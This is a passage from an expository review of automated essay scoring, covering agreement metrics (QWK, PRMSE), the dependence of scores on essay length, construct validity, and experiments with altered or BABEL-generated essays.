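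A combined reference score favours the systems, and Uto (2026) calculated the size of the advantage in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* If each rater's score is the human true score plus an independent error, and the errors vary as much as the true scores, then half the variance in each rating is error and two raters' scores correlate at 0.50. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so true scores account for two-thirds of the variance in the average. A machine exactly as accurate as either rater would correlate with that average at the square root of 1/2 × 2/3, or 0.58, and so would appear to beat the raters' 0.50. A machine that predicted true scores perfectly would reach the square root of 2/3, or 0.82. QWK takes nearly the same values as the correlation if the means and spreads match.

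Under Uto's method, a machine as accurate as one rater would have a QWK of 0.78 on sets 1 and 7. The median systems of 2012 reached 0.78 and 0.77, so they matched a single rater on those sets.

Perelman put more weight on the rule used in sets 3 to 6, where the reference was the higher of the two ratings. A system could learn to round up, which a rater trying to score accurately could not do. In set 5, for example, the raters' averages were 2.31 and 2.35, the reference average was 2.51, and the systems' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54. Later evidence suggests, however, that this rule mattered little for QWK and that the systems' advantage came mainly from being compared with a combined score. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (2023), trained the same kind of model on the higher rating and then on the mean of the two. For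 their most accurate method, QWK on these four sets changed by less than 0.01.

Some of Perelman's comparisons are unfair to the scoring systems. On set 1, the two raters gave the same score to 64% of essays, and the best system matched the reference score on only 47%. But the raters used a six-point scale, while the systems had to predict the exact sum of two ratings, which could take eleven values.

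The study reported no tests of statistical significance. With nine systems, nine sets of scores and five measures of agreement, it produced 405 figures, and Perelman pointed out that some would be high by chance. Shermis told the press in 2013 that major vendors had agreed to take part only if the study ran no significance tests. According to Inside Higher Ed, he added that others could analyse his work further. Critics could do only limited analysis without the scored test essays, which Perelman urged the researchers to publish.

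The 2012 results support a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. A typical commercial system could match one human rater on some prompts but not on others, and 28 of the systems' 81 QWK values were below 0.70.

### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

Scorers trained on human scores from the same dataset now do as well as a single rater, and sometimes better. In *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, Ormerod and Kehat (2025) fine-tuned six models on the 17,307 training essays in ASAP 2.0 and tested them on the other 7,421. The models' QWK values ranged from 0.784 to 0.798, compared with 0.745 between human raters. A combined reference score could explain the whole difference. If the reference were the average of two ratings, Uto's formula implies that a machine exactly as accurate as one rater would reach about 0.80.

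Agreement also differed between grades, which the overall figures do not show. About 80% of the test essays came from grade 10, where QWK was about 0.80 to 0.81. In grades 6 and 8 it was 0.64 to 0.70. The models had far fewer training essays from those grades, and a narrower range of scores could also lower QWK. Without figures for agreement between the human raters in each grade, it is impossible to tell how much worse the models really were on younger students' essays.

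Results on other datasets are a little lower. In *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a BERT-based model separately on each of three datasets. For overall scores, their best versions reached a QWK of 0.78 on ASAP++, 0.73 on TOEFL11 and 0.73 on ELLIPSE.

A lower QWK can reflect less reliable human ratings rather than a weaker scorer. On the six ELLIPSE traits, pairs of human raters agree at only 0.50 on average. Uto calculates that a machine as accurate as one rater would reach 0.58 against the average of two raters' scores, and that a perfect predictor of true scores would reach 0.82. A strong published model averaged 0.69. Its developers divided the data differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the model appears to predict the average of two ratings clearly better than a third rater would. On the original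 ASAP dataset, the corresponding figures are 0.81 for a machine as accurate as one rater, 0.93 for a perfect predictor and 0.82 for a strong model. That model's lead over a single rater is too small to mean much, given that its developers also used slightly different reference scores.

### Errors that agreement does not reveal

DeBERTa, one of Ormerod and Kehat's models, can read only the first 512 tokens of an essay (a token is a word or part of a word), so it misses the end of longer essays. Its QWK was still 0.790, the same as that of ModernBERT, which can read about 8,000 tokens. Many essays in the dataset fit within DeBERTa's limit, and the opening of a long essay is probably a good guide to the rest. But a long essay with a strong opening and an incoherent conclusion could receive an undeserved score. Ormerod and Kehat argue that developers should use models that can read longer texts,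 even if agreement does not improve, because a model that reads only part of an essay can hardly assess its organisation.

Agreement is even less informative about faults that the raters share. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) cites research in which raters typically undervalued answers in non-standard English that were functionally equivalent to standard English ones. If most raters do this, averaging their scores does not remove the bias, and a machine trained on those scores will tend to learn it. The machine will then agree with the raters more closely than one that judged the content fairly.

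High agreement between machines and raters, or among the raters themselves, does not rule out a shared error, such as rewarding an essay for its length. Detecting one requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as another measure of the students' writing or an experiment that changes an essay's length but not its quality.

### How QWK depends on the scores

Even as a measure of agreement, QWK is hard to compare across datasets. Doewes and colleagues showed that it can change when researchers combine the same human ratings differently. On set 3 of ASAP, their best method had a QWK of 0.675 when they averaged the two ratings and 0.702 when they added them, enough to cross the usual threshold of 0.70. Rounding is the likely explanation, since doubling every score would not in itself change QWK. Ratings of 2 and 3 add up to 5, but their average of 2.5 has to be rounded to 2 or 3, which discards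 information.

QWK also depends on how the scores are distributed. Doewes and colleagues started from a table of human and machine scores for ASAP set 4, which uses a scale from 0 to 3. The machine's score matched the human score exactly on 66% of the essays, and QWK was 0.765. They then altered the table so that more of the agreements were on a score of 1, while keeping exact agreement at 66%, and QWK fell to 0.599. When they moved the largest group of agreements from a middle score to one end of the scale, QWK rose to 0.855.

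In a more extreme example, two raters give the same score to 996 of 1,000 essays, nearly always a 9, but QWK is only about 0.49. Doewes and colleagues treat this as a paradox. It is less strange if the scores are meant to distinguish between writers. The raters agree that almost all the essays deserve the same score, but they mostly disagree about the few that might not. QWK is a reasonable measure of how well they distinguish those essays, but a poor measure of how often they would give a student the same score.

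Stretching compressed scores can also raise QWK, as in the earlier six-essay example. Choi and colleagues stretched a trained model's predictions, which they call score alignment, and average QWK on the ELLIPSE traits rose from 0.639 to 0.661. The improvement is useful if students receive the scores without further adjustment, but it is not evidence that the model has learned more about writing.

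Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, also found that QWK could be unstable or misleading, depending on the number of essays, the balance of scores and the length of the scale. They favour variants of Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. Doewes and colleagues found that kappa was less sensitive to the scale when disagreements were weighted by their size instead of the square of their size. Neither change would reveal a fault that the raters and the machine share, and both would need a new threshold, because the 0.70 rule was written for QWK and correlation.

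### PRMSE: predicting the human true score

The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) deals with a different weakness, which is that QWK falls when the human ratings are noisy, however good the machine is. PRMSE compares the machine score, *M*, with the human true score, *T*. Without any information about an essay, the best guess at its true score is the overall mean, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance of *T*. PRMSE is the proportion of this error that the machine score removes:

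$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{var}(T)}$$

Here *E* stands for the average over all essays. PRMSE is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for a machine that gives every essay the mean score, and negative for a machine whose scores are worse than that.

Casabianca and colleagues express PRMSE in terms of three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the machine score and the true score.
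- δ (delta) is the mean machine score minus the mean true score, divided by the standard deviation of the true scores. It measures average leniency or harshness.
- γ (gamma) is the standard deviation of the machine scores divided by ρ times the standard deviation of the true scores. It is 1 when the machine scores have the spread that minimises squared error.

The formula follows from expanding the average squared difference, where μ stands for a mean and SD for a standard deviation:

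$$E[(M-T)^2] = (\mu_M-\mu_T)^2 + \text{SD}(M)^2 + \text{SD}(T)^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SD}(M)\,\text{SD}(T)$$

By definition, the difference in means is δ SD(*T*), and SD(*M*) is γρ SD(*T*). Substituting these and dividing by the variance of *T* gives δ² + γ²ρ² + 1 − 2γρ². Subtracting that from 1 gives

$$\text{PRMSE} = 2\gamma\rho^2 - \gamma^2\rho^2 - \delta^2 = \rho^2 - \rho^2(1-\gamma)^2 - \delta^2$$

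Suppose the machine scores correlate with the true scores at 0.9, have the best possible spread (γ = 1) and are right on average (δ = 0). PRMSE is then 0.9², or 0.81. If the machine scores are too high by 0.3 of a standard deviation on average, PRMSE falls by 0.3², or 0.09, to 0.72. The developer could recover the loss by subtracting a constant from every score. Rescaling the scores can correct γ but can't improve ρ, which depends on the information the machine extracts from the essays.

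PRMSE is highest when the machine scores have a narrower spread than the true scores, because an uncertain prediction should stay closer to the mean. With ρ at 0.9, the best spread is 90% of the true spread. Widening the machine scores to match the true spread exactly would lower PRMSE slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80.

Nobody can observe a true score directly, so researchers estimate the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) from essays with two independent ratings. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at 0.80. The true scores then have a variance of 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is rater error. If the average squared difference between the machine and one rater is 0.36, rater error accounts for 0.20 of it and machine error for the other 0.16. PRMSE is 1 − 0.16/0.80, or 0.80.

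### When QWK and PRMSE disagree

A very good machine can have a low QWK if the human ratings are noisy. For example, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.50, a machine that predicted every true score perfectly would have a PRMSE of 1, but its QWK with one rater would be only 0.67. It would fail the 0.70 test because of the rater's errors.

The opposite can happen when the machine scores have the wrong mean or spread. Casabianca and colleagues took automated scores for a short writing task in an English test for schoolchildren and deliberately made them worse. Widening their spread reduced PRMSE from 0.99 to 0.68, but QWK was still 0.85. Shifting their mean gave a PRMSE of 0.66 and a QWK of 0.78.

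The real test item mentioned earlier had a PRMSE of only 0.25, although Casabianca and colleagues report a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 for it. They do not explain this combination, and the usual formulas can't produce it if all three figures come from the same essays and the rater's errors are independent of the machine's. If human and machine scores have the same mean and both have a variance of 1, a QWK of 0.86 implies an average squared difference of 0.14 × 2, or 0.28. PRMSE would then be at least 0.72, whatever the amount of rater error. Even with the most unequal spreads that a QWK of 0.86 allows, it would be at least about 0.43.

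The figures may conflict because they came from different samples. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers calculated QWK on all the essays but estimated the true-score variance from a double-rated group whose scores had a variance of 0.35 instead of 1. If raters correlated at 0.80 in that group, the true-score variance would be 0.28 and the rater error variance 0.07. Subtracting that error from the same squared difference of 0.28 leaves 0.21, so PRMSE would be 1 − 0.21/0.28, or 0.25. Rounding, correlated errors or chance in a small sample could also have contributed. A testing programme that found such a conflict would need to check its samples and calculations before trusting either figure.

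Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a minimum PRMSE unless there is other evidence for using the scores. They based this on how altering the automated scores for one task affected students' overall results. On the shortest version of the test, where that task carried about 9% of the points, the original automated scores placed 98.8% of students at the same level as human scoring did. Widening the spread of the scores reduced this agreement to 98.7%, while shifting their average reduced it to 92.2%, although PRMSE was nearly the same in both cases. Adding random noise until PRMSE fell to 0.46 reduced agreement to 90.0%. Because the study altered only one task, 0.70 is a provisional guide.

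PRMSE does not correct for bias that raters share. If all raters overvalue length, that bias is part of the true score, and a machine can reach a PRMSE of 1 by reproducing it.

Estimating PRMSE requires a second human rating, but only for a sample of essays. In the English test, 568 of the 11,532 students, about 5%, had two human scores. The sample must be representative and large enough to give a stable estimate of rater error, and the raters must work independently. An archive that holds only one score per essay, or only the final score after raters have settled their differences, is not enough.

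## Text features, essay length and other measures of writing

Researchers can find faults that an automated scorer shares with its human raters by comparing the text features it counts with what the test is meant to measure, or by comparing its scores with measures other than ratings of the same essay.

### What e-rater's features cover

E-rater is the easiest scorer to examine because ETS has published its features and some of their weights. Attali and Burstein fitted the ten features to human scores on essays from grades 6 to 12, the TOEFL and the two tasks of the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights. Organisation accounted for 22% of the total weight for TOEFL essays and 33% for grade 7. E-rater comes closest to measuring content with two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the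 same prompt, and they averaged 15%.

The two most heavily weighted features, organisation and development, measure less than their names suggest. Organisation reflects how many of the expected parts an essay has, and development reflects the average length of those parts. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives a word count, so together the two features carry much the same information as length, at least until the essay has every part of the five-paragraph plan. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012), Perelman reports that Attali and Powers found in 2008 that they could replace both features with word count. Perelman objects that a string of rambling sentences does not develop an idea.

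Length also affects the error features, although they are rates per word. Many essays contain no errors of a given type, so Attali and Burstein added one to every count before dividing by length. An error-free essay of 450 words therefore has a rate of 1 in 450, a third of the 1 in 150 for an error-free essay of 150 words.

Perelman, a committed opponent of automated scoring, reports that Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff argued in 2009 that e-rater's features correspond to the traits in a well-known classroom rubric: ideas, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. They also accepted that e-rater's coverage of the construct needed improvement. Perelman objects that they gave no evidence for the correspondence. It is plausible for conventions and word choice but hard to defend for ideas, since none of the ten features would distinguish a sound reason from an unsound one.

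According to Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, the ETS researcher Paul Deane argued in 2013 that the automated scorers of the time could not measure the meaningfulness of content, the quality of an argument or its rhetorical effect, and could measure organisation only indirectly. Text features are indirect evidence of the thinking behind an essay, since a student who has weighed an objection and one who has memorised a template may both use "however" and write three body paragraphs. Deane recommended that testing programmes combine automated scoring with human rating rather than abandon it.

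Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, analysed e-rater's features using factor analysis, which looks for groups of measurements that rise and fall together. The features formed three groups, which Attali labelled word use, grammar and discourse. These groups are reassuring because they are close to what a language teacher would expect. But factor analysis only describes the measurements it is given, so it can't show which aspects of writing the features leave out.

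Agreement with raters also gives little guidance on how to weight the features. Attali and Burstein found that one fixed set of weights agreed with raters about as well as weights fitted separately to each prompt. If several weightings agree equally well, developers can choose among them on other grounds, such as expert judgement. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, asked ten writing experts to suggest weights. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, Ben-Simon and Bennett also warned that changing the weights from prompt to prompt to improve prediction may amount to redefining the construct each time.

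### How much of the score length explains

A regression on word count and its square alone explained 53% of the variance in human scores on TOEFL essays. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) takes this figure from *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004). It corresponds to a correlation of 0.73, so a program that only counted words would have passed the Williamson framework's minimum of 0.70 if its developers had used correlation as the test.

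Chodorow and Burstein also found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what essay length could predict. Total length was not one of its features, according to *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000). But some features were counts, such as the number of modal verbs ("would", "could"), and these tend to rise as an essay gets longer. A 2001 version depended less on length because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary.

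Other researchers have measured the association for other essays and scorers. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite Enright and Quinlan's figure for e-rater and Jones's 2006 figure for IntelliMetric, a commercial scorer. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite the figure for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

| Essays | Scored by | Variance associated with length |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL (Chodorow and Burstein) | Human raters | 53% |
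| SAT | Human raters | 39% |
| TOEFL (Enright and Quinlan) | E-rater | about 60% |
| Essays in Jones's study | IntelliMetric | 85% |
| TOEFL practice tests (Barkaoui and Woodworth) | E-rater | 69–79% |

The essays differ from row to row, so the table can't show that machines depend on length more than people do. Barkaoui and Woodworth's study is better evidence, because e-rater and human raters scored the same essays. E-rater's scores had correlations with length of 0.83 to 0.89, while the human raters scored separate traits, with no correlation above 0.80. Fleckenstein and colleagues also cite a study of essays from a national survey of American pupils, in which standard e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did.

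Developers can make automated scores less dependent on essay length. Attali gave all of e-rater's features equal weight instead of the weights that best predicted human scores. The resulting scores were just as reliable, and their correlation with length was significantly lower. At least part of e-rater's dependence on length therefore came from fitting its weights to the scores of human raters who score longer essays higher.

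### Length as a shortcut and as a fair sign

The association between essay length and scores has two possible explanations. Raters may reward length itself, using it as a shortcut for judging quality. Or length may be a fair sign of quality in timed writing, because an argument needs room for reasons and examples, and a fluent writer produces more of them in thirty minutes. The second explanation is especially plausible for people writing in a foreign language, who may have to spend much of their time finding words.

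Fleckenstein and colleagues tested both, first with 2,389 essays by 11th-grade students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. The researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening results, and confidence in writing English into a measure of proficiency. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variance in the human scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Proficiency and length correlated at only 0.36.

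The extra 24 percentage points are more than many who defend essay length as a measure of writing would expect, and the researchers suggest they may reflect bias. But their proficiency measure included no other sample of the students' writing. A student who reads English well may still be slow to organise an argument in it, and essay length could be measuring that difference.

In the second study, 84 trainee teachers each scored nine essays from the same collection. The researchers chose the essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores. The trainees gave short essays an average of 3.11 and long ones 2.70, the opposite of the supposed bias towards long essays. The gap was widest among the weakest essays (2.33 against 1.49).

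The trainees may have undervalued length, perhaps because long essays by learners contain more mistakes. Or the experts may have overvalued it, in which case a long essay with an expert score of 2 really was worse than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees noticed. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners were less biased than trained raters, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right because the experts' scores were its measure of quality.

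Perelman argues that the importance of length is an artefact of very short tests. In figures he compiled from several sources, including his own tests at MIT, length accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. In one study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%.

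These tests differed in much more than time. A word limit also makes essays more similar in length, which makes length a weaker predictor. Even if time is the main cause, the pattern fits both explanations, because fluency should matter most when time is short and hardly at all when everyone can finish. Perelman's figures do weaken the claim that a score dominated by length in a 25-minute test also measures how well someone writes with time to plan and revise.

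Better evidence would come from a second piece of writing by the same students, with ample time and a fixed length. If the scorer had weighted length too heavily, then among students with the same score on the timed essay, those who had written more should do worse on the second piece. If it had weighted length correctly, they should do about as well as the others. Another check is to have raters score only the first 150 words of each essay. If the writers of long essays still scored higher, length would be a sign of something raters can see in the prose, not just of how much the students wrote.

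Researchers can also remove length information from a scorer, as Chikake and Mihailov did in 2026, or add padding to essays and score them again. Padding matters even if length is a fair guide to quality on average, because length becomes a worse guide once weak writers learn that they can earn marks with extra words.

### Whether scores mean the same across tasks and occasions

Barkaoui and Woodworth asked whether e-rater measures the same qualities in different tasks and as students improve. They used 192 essays by 48 students at a high school in China. Each student took a TOEFL practice test twice, nine months apart. Both times they wrote an argumentative essay in 30 minutes (the independent task) and a summary of a lecture and a text in 20 minutes (the integrated task). Eleven experienced teachers rated the essays for separate traits. Each teacher rated different sets of essays for different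 traits, so that their impression of one trait would not affect their rating of another.

The researchers then calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two measures would be related among essays of the same length. For e-rater's score *E*, a human rating *H* and length *L*, the formula is

$$r_{EH\cdot L} = \frac{r_{EH} - r_{EL}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{EL}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}}$$

On the first independent task, for example, essay length correlated at 0.83 with e-rater's score and at 0.69 with the rating for organisation. If length were the only connection between the two scores, they would correlate at 0.83 × 0.69, or 0.57. They correlated at 0.59, so almost no correlation remained once length was held constant.

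| Human rating | Task | First test: ordinary (partial) | Second test: ordinary (partial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of language | Independent | 0.16 (0.20) | 0.52 (0.33) |
| Accuracy of language | Integrated | 0.18 (0.14) | 0.42 (0.45) |
| Organisation | Independent | 0.59 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.05) |
| Organisation | Integrated | 0.44 (−0.23) | 0.72 (0.26) |
| Argument quality | Independent | 0.52 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.24) |
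| Use of sources | Integrated | 0.57 (−0.10) | 0.85 (0.54) |

The ordinary correlations between e-rater scores and argument quality, 0.52 and 0.59, may partly reflect essay length. They fall to 0.14 and 0.24 when length is held constant. Neither of these is significantly different from zero, but with only 48 students the second is compatible with any true value from about −0.05 to 0.49. Holding length constant may also understate the relationship if better arguments need more words.

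The correlation between use of sources and e-rater's score changed most between the two tests, rising from 0.57 to 0.85. This suggests that the same score may reflect different qualities before and after a period of study. If so, a school that used e-rater to measure progress would find it hard to say what had improved. But the finding needs repeating with more students. Barkaoui and Woodworth made about 30 such comparisons, so one or two should look significant by chance, and the other differences they call significant are only barely so.

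Length also affects how well human raters agree with each other. When raters scored voice, the writer's presence in the text, their ratings correlated at 0.77 on average, but at only 0.39 with length held constant. For argument quality, the correlation fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, so length explained little of their agreement. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) found that human ratings of six traits correlated highly with each other and with holistic scores, largely because of length.

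### How rarely anyone scores the reasoning

Developers can't train or test a scorer on the quality of reasoning if no one has rated it. Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (2026), reviewed 46 studies from 2022 to 2025 in which large language models scored argumentative essays. Of the 29 datasets used in these studies, 22 had scores for separate traits, and those traits had 82 different names.

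The reviewers sorted these traits into categories from argumentation theory, placing some traits in more than one. On average, 86% of a dataset's traits concerned rhetorical effectiveness, which mostly meant clear language and orderly arrangement. Only 5% concerned logical cogency, meaning whether the premises are acceptable and support the conclusion. About 25% concerned how writers deal with the issue and with opposing views, and a similar share concerned norms of public debate, mainly whether writers justify their claims.

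Trait names don't reliably show what raters judged. Nine datasets have a trait called "content". In one, the rubric requires only that arguments be complete and on topic, while another also requires clarity and relevant supporting details. A model could therefore agree with raters on "content" in the first of these two datasets without assessing supporting details.

The 5% figure depends on how the reviewers classified the traits, which for some datasets they had to do from the names alone. Raters who judge support for claims are judging part of an argument's quality even if the reviewers put that trait in another category. The review also omits ICLE++, which includes a persuasiveness score. Still, reclassifying a few traits would not remove so large an imbalance. On most of these datasets, a language model that judged only style and structure would perform nearly as well as one that also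 reasoned well about arguments.

### Comparisons with other evidence of writing ability

Because ratings of the same essay have these limits, researchers have also compared essay scores with students' other writing and their grades. Powers and colleagues made this comparison with more than 2,000 prospective graduate students from 26 American colleges and universities. The main results come from about 900 who wrote both GRE tasks, one discussing an issue and one criticising an argument. The students also supplied two pieces of coursework, their grades and reports of their success as writers.

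| Outside measure | One human reader | Two human readers | E-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| The same coursework, graded by professors | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Self-comparison with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Reported success with kinds of writing | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
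| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The measures that correlated most strongly with human scores generally also correlated most strongly with e-rater's, and Powers and colleagues took this as a sign that human and e-rater scores reflect similar aspects of writing. They also stressed that the median correlation across their nine measures was almost the same for e-rater (0.16) and one reader (0.18). However, the median weights a student's overall grade average as heavily as samples of the student's writing. For the coursework graded by trained readers, the correlation was clearly lower for e-rater than for either one reader or two.

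Limited training data is a likelier cause of this gap than the narrower spread of e-rater's scores, which Powers and colleagues suggest contributed. E-rater normally needed at least 250 essays per prompt, and the researchers had between 101 and 149. Stretching e-rater's scores over a wider range would not have changed the correlations, though rounding them to whole numbers may have lost some information. Unreliable grading of the coursework does not explain the gap either, because both kinds of score were compared with the same coursework. The two pieces of coursework together had a reliability of only 0.57, but correcting for this would raise 0.38 to 0.50 and 0.24 to 0.32, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

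Habits that trained essay readers share may also explain some of the human advantage over e-rater. Two human readers' scores correlated more strongly with coursework grades than e-rater's did, by 0.14 when trained essay readers graded the coursework but by 0.04 when professors graded the same work. However, professors' standards vary from course to course, which lowers every correlation with their grades and makes any real difference harder to detect.

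E-rater worked better alongside a human reader than in place of one. Adding its scores to one reader's raised the correlation with reader-graded coursework from 0.31 to 0.33, while two readers together reached 0.38. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, Weigle's 2010 study of the TOEFL found that e-rater and human scores on the independent task were both related to non-test indicators of writing ability, which they read as evidence that the two kinds of score measure very similar constructs.

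Klein (2008), in *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers*, studied 1,359 students at 14 colleges. Only 323 had both human and machine scores on a 90-minute reasoning task, and 590 had both on GRE essays. For the reasoning task, students read documents about an accident on a company's skates and wrote a memo about its causes. ETS programs scored the memo for 40 specific points and for communication. Human and machine scores on the memo correlated almost equally with college grades (0.36 and 0.34), as did those on the GRE essays (0.25 and 0.22).

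Human scores on the memo correlated with the SAT at 0.51 and machine scores at 0.40, which does not quite support Klein's conclusion that the two kinds of score behave the same way. The difference is unlikely to be chance, given about 300 students and how closely the two sets of scores were related. Because the SAT is not purely a test of writing, the higher correlation does not make the human scores better, but the difference is a reason to doubt that human and machine scores measured exactly the same thing.

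When Klein averaged scores by college, human and machine scores correlated at 0.95 on the memo and 0.99 on the GRE. Averaging cancels individual errors, so the result supports using machine scores to compare colleges. It is weak evidence about what the machine scores measure, because human scores on two different reasoning tasks correlated at 0.91 when averaged by college, compared with 0.50 for individual students.

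### Why equal correlations do not prove equal constructs

Suppose college grades depend equally on fluency and reasoning, and the two are unrelated. Scores from a machine that measured only fluency would correlate with grades at 0.71. So would scores from a rater who judged only reasoning, even though the two sets of scores would be uncorrelated.

More generally, if two scores each correlate with an outside measure at *r*, their correlation with each other can be anything from 2*r*² − 1 to 1. If *r* is 0.95, the two scores must correlate at 0.80 or more. If *r* is 0.35, a typical value in these studies, the lower limit is about −0.75, so matching correlations with the outside measure are almost no evidence that the two scores agree with each other. Klein's human and machine scores correlated highly, at about 0.8, but that figure comes from comparing them directly, so it is again evidence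 of agreement with raters.

Rater error can also hide a difference between human and machine scores, because raters' chance errors lower the human score's correlation with other measures but are absent from e-rater's score. Suppose a human score with a reliability of 0.80 and a machine score both correlate with coursework at 0.40. The human true score then correlates with coursework at 0.40 divided by the square root of 0.80, or 0.45, so the machine predicts coursework less well than the raters' underlying judgment does, even though the observed correlations are equal.

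A higher correlation with another measure does not always make essay scores a better measure of writing. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which students wrote essays and took a short-answer test on the same topic. Scores from a program that analysed word meanings correlated with the test at 0.81, and human scores at 0.70. The program was therefore the better measure of what students knew about the topic, but not necessarily of how well they wrote.

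Outside measures are most informative when theory predicts that some should relate to the score more strongly than others. If e-rater neglects argument, its scores should predict the quality of reasoning in students' other work less well than human scores do, and the gap should be smaller for grammar. Powers and colleagues could not test this with overall grades for coursework. A test would require trained readers to grade the reasoning and the language of the coursework separately, without seeing the test essays.

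## Experiments with altered essays

Good arguments, length and correct spelling tend to occur together, so correlations can't easily show which of them affected an essay's score. An experiment can separate them by changing one thing about an essay and comparing the scores that the same scorer gives to both versions. If the construct excludes whatever changed, the score should stay the same, and any difference is construct-irrelevant variance. If the change damages something the construct includes, the score should fall, and a score that doesn't fall points to construct underrepresentation.

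Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, based their alterations on rubrics. They compared the rubrics of four major English tests and the ELLIPSE dataset, and found that all five reward accurate language, complex language and good organisation. They then made eight altered versions of each essay, including one with misspellings in half the sentences and one with all the sentences in random order. The effect of an alteration is the average change in score:

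$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left[S(t') - S(t)\right]$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the score of an original essay, *S*(*t*′) is the score of its altered version, and *N* is the number of essays.

The result is hard to interpret if the alteration changes more than one thing. Wang and colleagues checked this and found that GPT-4 Turbo left vocabulary and sentence structure almost unchanged when it corrected an essay's errors. Their attempts to make the language more complex are less clear-cut. In their printed example, a student's plan to open a shop becomes a plan to "inaugurate my own boutique", and the paragraph breaks disappear. Many raters would not give that version a higher score, so an automated scorer that did not score it higher would not necessarily be wrong. Having people score the altered essays too is safer.

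### Essays written to fool e-rater

ETS ran an early experiment on its own program, e-rater. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked experts in writing, computational linguistics and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Human experts also scored the essays. According to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, the writers found it easier to get an undeservedly high score than an undeservedly low one. Repeating the same paragraphs worked, as did varied sentence structure, linking phrases and sophisticated vocabulary. Because the writers were experts trying to fool the program, the experiment shows that these weaknesses existed but not how much an ordinary candidate could gain from them.

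Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not score essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS also changed the program. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later chapter on the same research, reports that newer versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human raters without an e-rater score.

Long words alone were less effective at raising scores. In 2014 ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman (2020) objects in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

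Perelman's own experiment was much more extreme. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. They designed it around the published descriptions of e-rater's features and finished it in four weekly meetings. One essay opens with "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman submitted 38 such essays to ETS's online practice service for the GRE. All received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6.

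Fourteen of those 16 essays were between 950 and 999 words long. To reach that length, Perelman interleaved paragraphs from two essays on the same keywords. Length therefore probably helped, but Perelman does not state how many of the other 22 essays were as long, so it is unclear how much it helped. The experiment does show that an essay can get e-rater's top score without making any sense.

In a reply from ETS, Cahill and colleagues confirmed the problem on a much larger scale by generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from five test tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with added features for coherence and grammaticality, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks but made little or no difference on the other two. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

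Their solution was another flag, based on a classifier trained on e-rater's feature values for BABEL essays and for real students' essays. It separated the two without error on 41,260 new essays. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations. Their table shows 90 flagged essays, although their summary gives 76, which is the number for one task alone. Human raters had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or declared them unscorable, so the flag would do almost no harm to genuine candidates.

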